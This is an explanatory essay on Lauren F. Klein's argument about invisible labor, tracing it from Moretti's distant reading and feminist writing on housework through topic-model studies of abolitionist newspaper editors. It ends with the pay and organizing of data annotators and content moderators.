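# Lauren F. Klein on invisible labor and the politics of scale in computational text analysis

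## Distant reading, scale and the idea of invisible labor

Lauren F. Klein is an American scholar of early and nineteenth-century American literature and of the digital humanities, a field that uses computing to study literature, history and art and also examines computing critically. Emory University's profile, *Lauren Klein*, lists her as Professor of Data & Decision Sciences and English. At Emory she directs the Digital Humanities Lab and the Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network, and she previously taught at Georgia Tech. Unlike most literary scholars, she publishes at computational linguistics conferences as well as in literary journals. She and Matthew K. Gold edit the series *Debates in the Digital Humanities*. Her best-known book, *Data Feminism* (2020), written with Catherine D'Ignazio, applies feminist thinking about power to the collection and use of data, and one of its principles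 is "make labor visible". Also in 2020, she published *An Archive of Taste*, a study of race and eating in the early United States, and *Dimensions of Scale*, an essay in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association.

In that essay, Klein connected a dispute about how literary scholars should use computers to an older feminist argument about work that people do not count as work. The dispute began with an article that did not involve computers.

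### How "distant reading" came to mean computing

Close reading is the slow, detailed interpretation of a short text or passage. A critic may write a whole article about one sonnet, examining its word choice, syntax and the order of its ideas. Close reading was the core method of the New Criticism, the school that dominated American literature departments in the mid-twentieth century.

Franco Moretti, an Italian scholar of the novel, coined "distant reading" as a provocation against close reading. His objection was partly about scale. In *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000), he estimated that there were thirty thousand nineteenth-century British novels, or perhaps sixty thousand, since nobody really knew, and that the canon he worked on made up less than one per cent of published literature. Reading more would not close so large a gap, and he thought close reading could not either, because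 critics devote that much attention to single texts only if they believe that very few texts matter.

Moretti proposed that literary historians copy Immanuel Wallerstein, the sociologist of the capitalist "world-system", whose pages consist largely of quotations from other historians. Literary history would become "a patchwork of other people's research, without a single direct textual reading". His own example was the claim that on the edges of the literary world, the modern novel begins as a compromise between a western form and local material. Critics had noticed this pattern separately in Japan, India and Brazil. Moretti checked it against more than twenty independent critical studies, covering four continents and two hundred years, and found that they agreed. He stopped when the question became how narrators' voices differed from place to place, because answering it would have required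 analyzing texts in languages he did not know. He left that question to specialists in each national literature and called this division of labor inevitable.

Labor was therefore part of the idea of distant reading from the start. Moretti took the slogan "years of analysis for a day of synthesis" from the historian Marc Bloch, and in his scheme other people did the years of analysis. He named them in his article, so readers can see whose reading he relied on for each region. A chart of word frequencies in ten thousand scanned novels has no list of the people whose work it depends on unless its maker adds one.

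Distant reading became associated with computers only later. *The Doxa of Reading* (2017) traces the change through one scholar's experience. As a graduate student in 2008, he read Moretti's later book *Graphs, Maps, Trees* and took it as a reason to brush up his programming, but when he went back to Moretti's essays years afterwards, he found them strikingly nondigital. By 2016 Gold and Klein were using the term for reading large amounts of text with digital tools. *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* (2026) still uses it in this sense, defining distant reading as the computational analysis of thousands of books, in less detail than close reading, and it credits Moretti's article with the name.

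Counting is older than the term "distant reading" and the software used for it, as Digital Humanities Now's *A Broader Purpose* (2018), the text of a conference talk, points out. Sociologists and linguists had long done it, and so had a few critics, including Janice Radway. For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Radway used questionnaires and interviews to study a group of women who bought romance novels through one bookstore. She concluded that reading was their way of declaring independence from their duties as wives and mothers. Her work is a counterexample to the simplest feminist criticism of quantitative work, that numbers by their nature miss women's lives.

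### Two ends of one line

The idea that "close" and "distant" reading sit at opposite ends of a line comes from Moretti's own wording. He wrote that ambition is "directly proportional to the distance from the text", so a scholar who wants to understand the whole system has to give up the single page. This makes some sense. *Supporting Expert Close Analysis of Historical Scientific Writings* (2020) contrasts close readers, who have full control of their analysis, with distant readers, who see only what their software derives from the text, such as counts, topics or lists of names.

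In practice, scholars also combine close and distant reading. The same paper proposes the term "near-by reading" for computer-aided analysis of a text that the analyst already knows well, and it cites much earlier work that alternates between the two methods. The pop music paper recommends that scholars always pair distant methods with traditional close study. It also reports several worries from the humanities that support this pairing: that close reading will disappear, that the tools will dictate which hypotheses scholars can form, and that scholars who look at the data before forming a conjecture will have nothing left to test it on.

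Such compromises move the scholar toward the middle of the line between close and distant reading, but they still assume that line. Moretti's article does not fit on it very well. He said that distance brings into focus units much smaller than a text, such as devices and tropes, as well as much larger ones, such as genres. "Distant" therefore covers both extremes of size, and it means that the individual work is no longer the unit of study.

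Katherine Bode went further in *The Equivalence of "Close" and "Distant" Reading* (2017), arguing that distant reading had inherited from the New Criticism it claimed to oppose a neglect of textual scholarship, the study of how a work came to exist in the versions that survive. Combining close and distant reading would not fix a problem they share, so Bode proposed a new object of study modeled on the scholarly edition. An edition records decisions that a bare text file leaves out, such as which version was used, where it came from and what was changed. Klein also moves away from a single line between close and distant reading, proposing instead a space of several dimensions, one of which runs from visible to invisible.

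### Klein's talk on Moretti

Klein had raised the question of visibility two years earlier, in the 2018 talk *Distant Reading after Moretti*. Women had by then accused Moretti of sexual misconduct during the #MeToo movement, accusations that he denied. Klein asked what scholars should now do about distant reading. She did not argue that Moretti's conduct discredited his method, which would have been a poor argument. She drew on the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed, who holds that harassment is a structural problem as well as a personal one. Institutions usually keep their inquiries confidential, so the people involved stay, their networks survive, and nobody outside the case learns enough to see a pattern.

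Klein used this to reopen older questions about gender and power in distant reading, which she wrote in lower case to mean the statistical and linguistic methods that scholars apply to texts at scale. She claimed that work at scale can leave structures of power unseen. As a remedy, she proposed connecting "the project of distant reading to the project of structural critique", as quoted in *Text Analysis, Structural Power, and Structural Inequalities*, a class blog post about the talk.

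The analogy between harassment inquiries and text analysis holds only in part. Patterns in confidential inquiries stay hidden because somebody has sealed the file, whereas word counts more often miss patterns because nobody put the relevant category into the data, a gap scholars can try to fill. The literary scholars So and Roland, who work on race and distant reading, credit Klein and Roopika Risam with documenting that many digital collections and tools fail to register racial difference. But they also show that when a researcher labels novels by the writer's race, the computer treats as one group writers who may use the same word quite differently, and not every black novelist writes what critics would call black literature. They note that online advertisers sort people by race and vocabulary in much this way.

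### Housework and the word "invisible"

Klein took her vocabulary for what goes unseen from feminist studies of housework. The sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels, who gave the concept its usual name, began *Invisible Work* (1987) with the ordinary meaning of "work" as what people have to do in order to get paid. That definition leaves out housework, volunteering, and the effort that holds daily life together and keeps institutions running. There is also a moral expectation that people contribute to society by working, so a woman whose activities do not count as work loses respect as well as income. Daniels wanted to broaden the concept of work so that those who do this work would regain some of that respect.

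Before Daniels, Mariarosa Dalla Costa, whose essay gave the Wages for Housework campaign of the 1970s its theory, had written that the housewife's role in production stayed invisible because only its product, the laborer she raised and looked after, could be seen. In the campaign pamphlet *Wages against Housework*, the activist and theorist Silvia Federici (1975) explained how housework is hidden. A wage, however unfair, at least identifies its recipient as a worker and lets her bargain over hours, tasks and pay. Housework is unpaid, so it passes for an expression of female nature or love, and a wife who objects to it is treated as a nag rather than a worker in a dispute. Demanding a wage makes the work visible, which Federici called "the most indispensable condition to begin to struggle against it". She meant the demand as a first step toward refusing housework, not as a way for women to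 keep doing it for money.

Angela Davis, the philosopher and activist, agreed that housework was "virtually invisible" but thought the campaign was wrong to seek wages for it. In *The Approaching Obsolescence of Housework*, a chapter of her book *Women, Race and Class* (1981), Davis put the average housewife's chores at three to four thousand hours a year and said people notice this work mainly when it is left undone. But some women had been paid for housework for generations. By 1930, on Davis's figures, three in five Black women who worked outside their homes were domestic servants. In 1976 full-time household workers earned $2,732 on average, and 40 percent still received substandard wages several years after the minimum wage law was extended to them. Pay had brought these women neither status nor a decent living. Davis wanted jobs for women on equal terms, public child care, and a housework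 industry with trained, well-paid crews.

Davis's evidence refutes the idea that a wage raises the standing of household work. It is weaker evidence against Federici's narrower claim that the lack of a wage hides the work. Davis reports that household workers spent more than fifty years organizing, pressed employers to define their duties clearly, and called one of their main unions Household Technicians of America. A housewife had no employer to make such demands of. The wage made the work countable but left it poorly paid, which suggests that being paid and being valued are separate matters.

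An essay on care work in Viewpoint Magazine suggests why. When care moves from the home into the market, people class it as unskilled work that anyone could do, because women have always done it without pay. The low status of those who take the jobs, often people of color or recent immigrants, lowers its standing further, so on this account the label "unskilled" describes the worker at least as much as the task.

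The visibility of a chore can also change. Davis recalled that women in colonial America made their households' cloth, candles and soap, and that their work lost its standing only after factories took over making these goods and left women with the cleaning. Star and Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting.

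### Four things the word can mean

As the term has spread, its meaning has become looser. Hatton's *Mechanisms of invisibility* (2017), a review of the research since Daniels, found little agreement on what invisibility means or what produces it, and proposed three kinds of cause: cultural, legal and spatial. The notes to a lecture Klein gave for an online course, Complexity Explorer's *Guest Lecture* (2023), mention two senses in which housework is invisible. It is out of sight because it happens inside the home, and it is unpaid, so a capitalist society does not recognize it as work.

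Separating four conditions makes it easier to judge claims about editors, annotators and other workers. Work may be unseen, meaning that those who depend on it never observe anyone doing it. It may be unpaid. It may be uncredited, with no name attached to the result. And it may be rated as unskilled, when employers or the public assume that anybody could do it. Klein does not draw this division, and it differs from Hatton's scheme, which sorts causes rather than the conditions a worker may be in. Three simple cases show that a worker can be in one of these conditions without being in another.

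| | Unseen | Unpaid | Uncredited | Rated as unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housewife | Yes, outside the home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credited but unpaid editor | Mostly; readers see only the printed page | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Paid but unnamed typist | By readers, though not by the office | No | Yes | Often |

The housewife meets all four conditions, which may be why writers who began with housework could use one word for all of them. The editor is named on the masthead, but the finished issue doesn't show how she chose and cut material or coaxed contributors. The typist is paid but not credited. She may also do unpaid work as part of her paid job. Federici asked whether a secretary who brings her boss coffee and listens to his marital problems is doing secretarial work or a personal favor.

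Labor is not invisible in the feminist sense merely because nobody sees it. An anesthetized patient does not see the surgeon work, but nobody thinks surgeons are undervalued for that reason. The labor must also meet at least one of the other conditions, and the remedy depends on which. The typist needs credit in the book, which a wage would not give her, while the editor is already named in print but still needs an income. The evidence differs too, since account books show who was paid, mastheads show who was credited, and job grades show whose skill an employer recognized. Computational analysis of the printed words alone might detect traces of an editor's unseen choices in what her newspaper ran, but it could not show whether anyone paid her.

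## The 2020 essay: finding editors' work with a topic model

*Dimensions of Scale* looks for traces of editors' choices in the contents of their newspapers. In the abstract, Klein proposes that scale has several dimensions, including one from visible to invisible. She places editing toward the invisible end and argues that topic modeling and statistics can help identify and describe it. She also extends the point to the labor behind quantitative research today.

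"Dimension" is partly a metaphor here, because a scholar can move from close to distant reading by adding texts but has no comparable way to add visibility. But visibility and distance do vary independently, as Klein's argument requires. For example, a biographer reading one editor's letters and a programmer counting words in thousands of articles may be looking for the same hidden work. Klein also doesn't expect computers to uncover everything. In a 2015 talk, *The Carework and Codework of the Digital Humanities*, she argued that the field is most powerful when it also calls attention to knowledge that stays out of reach.

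### Two editors

Mary Ann Shadd (1823–93) was a Black abolitionist and teacher who emigrated from the United States to Canada and later became a lawyer. She founded and edited the *Provincial Freeman*. *Abolitionist Networks* (Soni, Klein and Eisenstein, 2021) describes her as the first Black woman known to have edited a newspaper in North America. The newspaper took uncompromising positions and had trouble finding readers. When Shadd announced her departure in 1855, she wrote that she had "broken the Editorial ice" for Black women, and that few if any women had faced what she had.

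Lydia Maria Child (1802–80) was a white novelist who had also written children's stories and a bestselling cookbook. In the early 1840s she edited the *National Anti-Slavery Standard*, the official newspaper of the American Anti-Slavery Society, which was meant to be more moderate than *The Liberator*, the fiery paper William Lloyd Garrison edited. *TOME* (Klein and Eisenstein 2015), a report on an earlier software project, presents Child's appointment as Garrison's attempt to win women to the cause and quotes his remark that she could "impart useful hints to the government as well as to the family circle". But *Beyond the Digital Surrogate* (Klein 2014), a set of slides, dates the remark to 1829, more than ten years before Child took the job, so it shows what Garrison thought of her as a writer and is weak evidence of what he wanted from her as an editor.

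Child left the *Standard* in May 1843. In "Archiving Abolition", a 2013 interview on the history blog The Junto, Klein attributes the resignation to a quarrel over tone, in which Child refused to give her more radical friends the "hyena soup with brimstone seasoning" they wanted. Klein says these newspapers are worth studying both for such quarrels and for the range of people who wrote for them, Black and white, men and women, Northerners and Southerners.

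An editor decides which letters to print, what to cut, which speeches to copy from other papers and what goes on the front page, but she signs few of these decisions. According to Soni and colleagues, newspapers of the period usually had one to three editors, who were seldom replaced during a paper's run and tightly controlled its contents. If that is right, the whole paper is evidence of the editor's work, including the articles she did not write.

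### How a topic model works

A topic model sorts the words of a large collection into groups that tend to occur in the same documents. The common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. The researcher decides how many topics there will be. The software then assigns every word in every article to a topic at random, goes back through the words one at a time, and reassigns each of them according to two questions: how common is this topic in this article, and how common is this word in this topic? In simplified form,

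P(topic for this word) ∝ (topic's share of the article) × (word's share of the topic)

The first factor pulls the word "rights" toward a topic about women's rights in an article full of "husband", "wife" and "property", and toward a topic about civil rights in one full of "congress" and "constitution". After many passes, the groups change little. The software ignores grammar and word order, and it doesn't name the topics. Somebody has to read each word list and decide what subject, if any, it represents.

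The TOME project, which Klein began in 2013 with the computational linguist Jacob Eisenstein, tried this on the *Anti-Slavery Bugle*, an Ohio newspaper that ran from 1845 to 1861. Klein and Eisenstein asked for 100 topics and left the other settings at their defaults. They got recognizable subjects, including the Mexican-American War, civil rights and women's rights, but also scanning errors, because software had read the text from page images. The civil rights topic contains "tho", evidently a misread "the", and the fragments "con" and "tion". The women's rights topic contains "sho", which must be "she".

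A topic about Native Americans also contained words for tigers, hyenas and antelopes. Klein and Eisenstein asked whether this reflected a figurative vocabulary for native peoples or a statistical accident. When they plotted the topic's words by how often they occurred in the same documents, the words for tigers and hyenas formed a cluster well away from "indian" and "tribes". The model had probably combined two subjects into one topic, so a critic who relied on the word list alone could have mistaken the combination for racial imagery.

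The random start also means that each run gives slightly different topics. In the Santa Fe Institute podcast episode *Lauren Klein on Data Feminism (Part 2)*, Klein says she has run probably hundreds of models on the abolitionist newspapers and always gets roughly the same set of topics, with one on cooking, one on abolition and one on war. The words within a topic are less stable, so she treats the topic as the smallest unit that a scholar can interpret. This is a useful warning to people trained to read single words closely.

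### From a topic to an editor

TOME's designers wanted to know whether Child had used the language of the home to argue for equal rights or had argued as the male editors did. The first version of the tool could not answer this, since it covered only the *Bugle*. Answering it takes a measure that connects topics with editors. In the lecture that Complexity Explorer summarizes, Klein uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

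PMI = log₂ [ P(topic, editor) / (P(topic) × P(editor)) ]

Suppose a topic fills 4% of the collection and 10% of one editor's pages, and her pages make up 5% of the collection. The topic and the editor then occur together in 0.5% of the collection (10% of 5%). If they were unrelated, the figure would be 0.2% (4% of 5%). The ratio is 2.5, so the score is log₂(2.5), or about 1.32. A score of zero would mean she gave the topic an average share of her pages, and a negative score would mean she gave it less.

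PMI favors rare topics. One that fills 0.1% of the collection and 0.5% of the editor's pages scores 2.32, well above the first topic, though it may amount to only a few columns. A bigger problem is that the score also depends on when an editor worked. Suppose the topic in the first example is the fighting over slavery in Kansas, and every newspaper of the later 1850s gave it 10% of its space. An editor who worked only in those years would still score 1.32 against the whole collection, even though she gave the topic no more space than her contemporaries did. Measured against other papers of the same years, her score would fall to zero. Comparing editors only with their contemporaries is an easy correction, and any claim about an editor's choices needs it.

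Klein concludes that Shadd and Child both used editing to form communities and build worlds. She presents the results as additional evidence for the existing argument that women, and Black women in particular, were at the forefront of abolition. Soni and colleagues report two narrower findings from the essay, that the *Standard* carried more material related to women and that *The Christian Recorder*, a Black church newspaper, was mostly religious. Topic models are well suited to these narrower claims. Showing that an editor was building a community requires evidence about her purposes and readers, so topic shares can help only alongside her letters, her editorials and the articles themselves.

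### Which newspapers changed the meanings of words

A year later Klein and Eisenstein, with Sandeep Soni, moved from studying topics to studying single words. They asked which newspapers first used a word in a new sense and which followed. They used ten newspapers from 1827 to 1865, about 90,000 articles after cleaning, and divided the years into ten equal periods.

They used word embeddings. A word's embedding is a list of numbers, 100 in this study, that summarizes which words tend to appear near it. Words with similar neighbors get similar lists. Each word's embedding had a fixed part, a part for the period, and a part for the particular newspaper in that period. If a word's neighbors changed a great deal over time, they counted its meaning as changed. The neighbors of "justice", for example, changed from words like "judges" and "trial" to "liberty", "equality" and "oppression".

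To find out whether newspaper A led newspaper B, they calculated a ratio, in which the dot stands for the similarity of two embeddings:

Lead(A → B) = (A early · B late) / (B early · B late)

The ratio is above 1 when B's later use of the word is more similar to A's earlier use than to B's own earlier use. For example, invented similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a ratio, or lead, of 1.5. If both papers change how they use the word at the same time, perhaps because of a war, the ratio stays near 1.

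Some leads will appear by chance, and papers that published early or published a lot have an advantage. Soni and colleagues therefore made 100 scrambled copies of the collection, randomly swapping words between newspapers while keeping each paper's size in each period. They kept a lead only if its score was above the 95th percentile of scores from the scrambled copies. This left 435 cases of one newspaper leading another on one word.

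*The Liberator* came out as the strongest leader and the *Standard* as the most frequent follower. That pair accounted for 32 of the 435 cases, more than any other pair. Two papers, the *Provincial Freeman* and *The Lily* (a white-edited women's suffrage paper), led often but rarely followed, and women had edited both. *The Lily* led on the broader meaning of "justice", with *The Liberator* as its main follower. The *Standard* followed the *Freeman* far more than the *Freeman*'s small circulation would suggest, and Frederick Douglass's newspapers followed it too.

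The test for chance is easier to pass than its one-in-twenty threshold implies. With ten newspapers, there are up to ninety leader-follower pairs for each word. The method picks the pair with the highest score and then tests it as though it were the only candidate, so some of the 435 cases are probably noise.

The *Freeman*'s short run may also explain the finding that it rarely followed other newspapers. The formula requires a leader to have pages only in the earlier of two periods, but a follower must have pages in both. Each period in the study is nearly four years long, and the *Freeman*, which first appeared in 1854, lasted only a few years, so it had little opportunity to follow. The scrambled copies guard against false leads but don't correct for this limitation. The evidence that the *Freeman* led is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did not follow.

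*Godey's Lady's Book*, a women's magazine that rarely covered politics, was among the most prominent leaders, which raises a different doubt. Many of the words that changed were also ordinary ones, such as "growing", "writing", "hoped" and "courage". Klein takes them as a sign that the newspapers were changing how people talked about political change, but they might equally reflect a general drift in prose style that had little to do with slavery. Sociolinguists have long found that women tend to lead changes in pronunciation and grammar. If the same is true of word meanings, women's papers could lead changes in language without leading the movement.

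In the same interview, Klein says the article avoided the word "influence" so that nobody would read a causal claim into it, because too many outside causes could explain the changes. This caution is right, but the published article uses the word repeatedly and offers its chart as evidence of the influence that Shadd "commanded". The method measures the order in which newspapers adopted new uses of words, and two newspapers could both have picked up a new use from a third outside the collection.

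### From a newspaper to the person editing it

A sound result about a newspaper may not hold for its editor. In the podcast interview, Klein says Child was quick to adopt other papers' new uses of words but never innovated herself. But Child edited the *Standard* for only about two years, and the study covers the paper from 1840 to 1865, so most of this adoption happened, or could have happened, under other editors. The results for the *Freeman* are easier to attribute to Shadd because the paper's whole run was short, though she too announced her departure only a year after the first issue in the study's list.

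If "freedom" appeared in the *Freeman* in a new sense, that sense may have come from Shadd, her correspondents, or a speech she printed. Choosing the speech was editorial work, so a match between topic and editor may still be informative, but the speech's vocabulary is harder to credit to her because the words were someone else's.

Reprinting makes this worse, because nineteenth-century newspapers constantly copied from each other. Soni and colleagues removed every article that shared eight or more consecutive words with another in the collection. This makes sense for studying how words change, since a speech printed in five papers could look like a change of meaning in all five. But deciding what to reprint was a large part of an editor's job, and the filter removes much of the evidence of it. The filter also misses an article copied from a paper outside the collection if only one of the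 ten papers ran it. A scholar studying editorial labor would want to keep the reprints and ask who copied what from whom.

A better test would use changes of editor, when a paper keeps its name, its town and many of its readers. If its mix of topics shifts at that point and those of rival newspapers do not, the editor becomes a much more plausible cause. The *Bugle* changed editors several times, and Klein and Eisenstein had noticed that this raised the question of how far its themes reflected its current editor. Letters could then show whether the shift was deliberate. Klein's essay cites one that Child wrote in March 1842, in the middle of her editorship, as well as her printed farewell.

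### Da's objection and Bode's

The literary scholar Nan Z. Da attacked the whole field in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019), which Klein lists among her sources. Da tracked down other scholars' data and reran their studies. *Let's fight some more about the digital humanities!*, an excerpt in Digital Humanities Now from an admiring but critical reply, summarizes her charge that the field's claims fail statistical scrutiny, are artifacts of the data mining, or are true but banal.

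The abolitionist studies are open to each part of this charge. Historians already believed that the *Standard* followed *The Liberator*, and Soni and colleagues themselves call the finding unsurprising. It is still useful, because a method that missed it would deserve no trust on anything else. The *Freeman* result is more interesting, but small samples and short runs also matter most there.

The reply to Da is that she sets a double standard. Hardly any interpretation in the humanities could meet the burden of proof she demands of quantitative claims, and that burden should be heavier for scholars who want counting to replace other kinds of reading than for those who, like Klein, want to add it to them. This defends Klein's general approach better than it defends any particular number, because a claim to have ruled out chance is a statistical claim and has to meet statistical standards.

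Katherine Bode's objection concerns which texts are in the data. In her Post45 review, *Katherine Bode, A World of Fiction*, Laura McGrath explains that Bode accuses distant readers of treating skewed collections as an objective record because they ignore how texts circulated and how institutions collected them. Bode has since built the kind of documented dataset she called for, covering about 9,200 works of fiction in Australian newspapers. More elaborate statistics would not replace such a dataset. The skew is well known for abolition. Libraries preserved the newspapers of white men more fully, and companies first digitized the titles that scholars already studied. Scrambling the words of ten surviving newspapers corrects for imbalances among those ten, but it can't account for newspapers that nobody kept.

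Soni and colleagues accept much of this. They borrow Bode's phrase "scholarly edition of a literary system" for their own collection, document each title and its editors, and call the collection far from exhaustive. *Culture, Theory, Data* (Underwood, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the best defense of working with such a collection, which comes from the literary scholar Michael Gavin. Gavin agrees that no archive gives the objective truth about the past, but he argues that writers mention what they think their readers will find relevant, so differences in the surviving texts reflect differences in what people then had in mind. This justifies comparing the *Freeman* with the *Standard*, but not claiming that Shadd "led the movement", since that ranks her against editors whose papers are lost.

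### The labor behind the analysis

Klein's essay ends by turning from nineteenth-century editors to the people who make quantitative research possible. Her own projects relied on such people. When a Santa Fe Institute interviewer asked her whom the conversation had left out, she named the many undergraduates who had passed through her lab, experimented with the newspaper data and helped her think. She said the work could not have happened without them, though their contribution is not directly visible in the published papers. The TOME report's personnel section lists three research assistants by their degree programs and does not name them.

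No topic model would find these students or the people who typed in the newspapers, because their work left no words of its own in the text. The 2021 study used text that the company Accessible Archives had keyed by hand, which contains far fewer errors than the scanned text that produced "tho" and "sho" in TOME. Soni and colleagues credit the company for it.

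## Who makes a dataset: curation, annotation and paid data work

A library's records can still show traces of the people who typed them. Using the digital catalog of the US Library of Congress, the historian Benjamin Schmidt plotted the year staff created each record against the year the book came out. The chart shows roughly when people typed in some ten million records, and in what order. It has steps where cataloguers went back and entered a whole subcollection in a short time, and lines at 1800 and 1900 because cataloguers who don't know a book's date enter the first year of the century.

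In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) use Schmidt's chart to illustrate the principle of their seventh chapter, "make labor visible". They argue that data science is the work of many people, and that others must be able to see that work before they can value it. They also reprint charts of the code that Klein's research group wrote between 2014 and 2019. The charts, which are generated automatically by GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, show how much the students contributed. But they count only code, so, as D'Ignazio and Klein point out, the project manager, the designer and the technical writer don't appear.

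Some projects leave out people who worked on a dataset by oversight, or because they have no time or money to trace everyone. Other omissions serve companies' interests. D'Ignazio and Klein take the idea of a "data supply chain" from Miriam Posner, a scholar of information studies, and companies have an interest in keeping the workers in that chain out of public view.

### The ranking of data work

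In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restate the principle and add that AI researchers treat modeling as the science and regard curating, labeling and documenting data as unskilled. They also say this ranking follows older rankings by gender, race and colonial power. Data scientists with credentials, mostly in rich countries, are at the top, and annotators and content moderators, many of them in poor countries, are at the bottom.

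*Data Feminism* cites a 2010 study of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which measured a 20 percent drop in US-based workers over eighteen months. D'Ignazio and Klein say the work was moving to countries with fewer or worse labor laws. The evidence is more mixed on gender than on geography. A 2011 documentary by Andrew Norman Wilson showed that the people scanning books for Google were disproportionately women and people of color, and that their ID cards kept them out of most of the campus. But the documentary covers only one workplace, and D'Ignazio and Klein note that the gender split on Mechanical Turk evened out over time.

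Klein and D'Ignazio also cite a Pew study in which 51 percent of US workers on Mechanical Turk had college degrees, although the tasks paid less than the minimum wage. This doesn't show that the tasks required a college education. Their case is stronger for curation, which involves deciding which sources represent a question and what is missing from them, the kind of judgment that archivists spend years learning.

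### Justice and accuracy

One argument for raising the status of data work is that people whose work makes a product possible deserve credit, decent pay and safe conditions, whether or not treating them better improves the product. Another is that if researchers neglect data work, their data will be poor and their models will make mistakes. Klein and D'Ignazio make both arguments, sometimes in the same paragraph, but the two don't always apply to the same cases. If someone in Nairobi labels every passage correctly for two dollars an hour, the first argument is a strong reason to treat them better, but the second gives no reason to because their labels are already accurate.

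For accuracy, they rely on Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Between May and July 2020 the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people building AI for uses where mistakes can hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West Africa, and 45 were men. The researchers coded the transcripts for "data cascades", meaning problems in the data that compound and do damage later, often once the model is in use. Of the interviewees, 92 percent had experienced at least one, and 45.3 percent two or more in a given project.

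The most common cause, which 54.7 percent reported, was messy conditions in the physical world. For example, models that developers had trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when specks of dust got onto the pictures. Also, 43.4 percent had made decisions about data that called for an expert in the subject. A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed the locations, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Conflicting incentives between developers and the partners who collected their data affected 32.1 percent, and poor documentation affected 20.8 percent. Some cascades took two or three years to show.

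The quotation in the paper's title comes from a developer working on health care in India. Interviewees said that models brought publications and jobs, while data work was slow, hard to track and rarely rewarded. The interviewees were well-educated developers, most of them men, describing part of their own job. This complicates the ranking that Klein and D'Ignazio describe, because it suggests that data work has low status even when high-status people do it.

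The study is good evidence that data problems are common and that developers blame the incentives. But the percentages are based on what people said in interviews, and Sambasivan and colleagues found many of their interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts. They had no comparison group of projects in which data work was well rewarded. They also interviewed developers, not annotators, so their results cannot show whether paying annotators more would produce better labels.

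In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) cite a later, more direct test of how data affects models. Longpre and colleagues (2024) trained 28 language models on data that differed in age, filtering and mix of subjects. The models did worse when the training text and the test text came from different periods, and further training on the task did not fix this. Because the experimenters varied the data deliberately, their results are stronger evidence than interviews that curation matters. But software did the filtering, so the results provide little evidence about the people who label data.

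### Three jobs compared

Work can be unseen, unpaid, uncredited or rated as unskilled, and jobs in the making of datasets combine these conditions differently.

One such job is correcting scanned text. *Data Feminism* mentions the crowdsourced correction of errors that software made in transcribing early modern books, and newspaper archives ask their readers to do the same.

Annotators also hand-labeled OntoNotes, a large collection of news and other texts. They marked its grammar, the senses of its words, and which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Programmers then used it to train common language-processing tools. OntoNotes is a dataset, though Klein and D'Ignazio call it a language model. They mention it because the US military funded it, and they don't discuss its annotators.

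They do discuss workers in Kenya who, they write, screened ChatGPT's potentially offensive responses "in real-time". The investigation they cite, by Billy Perrigo in *Time* magazine (2023), describes a different job. Employees of Sama, an outsourcing company, read and labeled passages about violence, hate and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

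| | Unseen | Unpaid | Uncredited | Rated as unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer correcting scanned newspapers | Yes | Yes | Mostly; a username at best | Often |
| OntoNotes annotator | Yes, by those who use the tools | No | Mostly; citations name the lead researchers | Less often, because the labels need some linguistics |
| Kenyan screener of harmful text | Yes | No, but the pay is very low | Yes | Yes |

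Volunteer work is the closest to housework, because organizers present it as a gift to the public, much as housework is treated as an expression of love. But volunteers can stop whenever they like without their families suffering for it. D'Ignazio and Klein add that only people with free time can volunteer. They cite a study of 29 countries in which women spent more than twice as much time on household tasks as men did, so housework keeps many women out of these projects.

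Unlike the housewife, the Kenyan screener has a wage and an employer to bargain with, so her situation is closer to that of the domestic servants Angela Davis described. But she has a problem most servants did not: one company employs her and another uses her labels. *Data Feminism* extends "invisible labor" to work that is "unwaged, underwaged, and even waged", which makes the term too broad to identify what is wrong or what would fix it.

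Annotators are also only partly comparable to editors such as Mary Ann Shadd and Lydia Maria Child. Both make many small unsigned judgments that shape the whole. But an editor has her own policy, while an annotator applies someone else's guidelines, and a supervisor may overrule her.

Housework is still unpaid, but video of it is now bought as training data. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her household chores so that developers can train robots on the footage.

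### Pay, strikes and legal action

Much of the recent reporting on data workers concerns Kenya. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, and Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, both describe underpaid workers there, and Koebler adds that some of them work behind sex chatbots. Moderators in Nairobi had formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, after what Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, presents as a series of problems at Sama. Kenyan annotators later founded the Data Labelers Association. Its founders told the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces, that a German works council had advised them on strategy. (A works council is an elected body that represents employees to management.)

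Workers have since organized across borders. According to the newsletter AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*, a global union alliance of content moderators started in 2025 with workers from nine countries. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better wages and leave. In late November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United. Dachwitz reports that the network hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Its money comes from a philanthropic organization in the network of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and not yet from members' dues.

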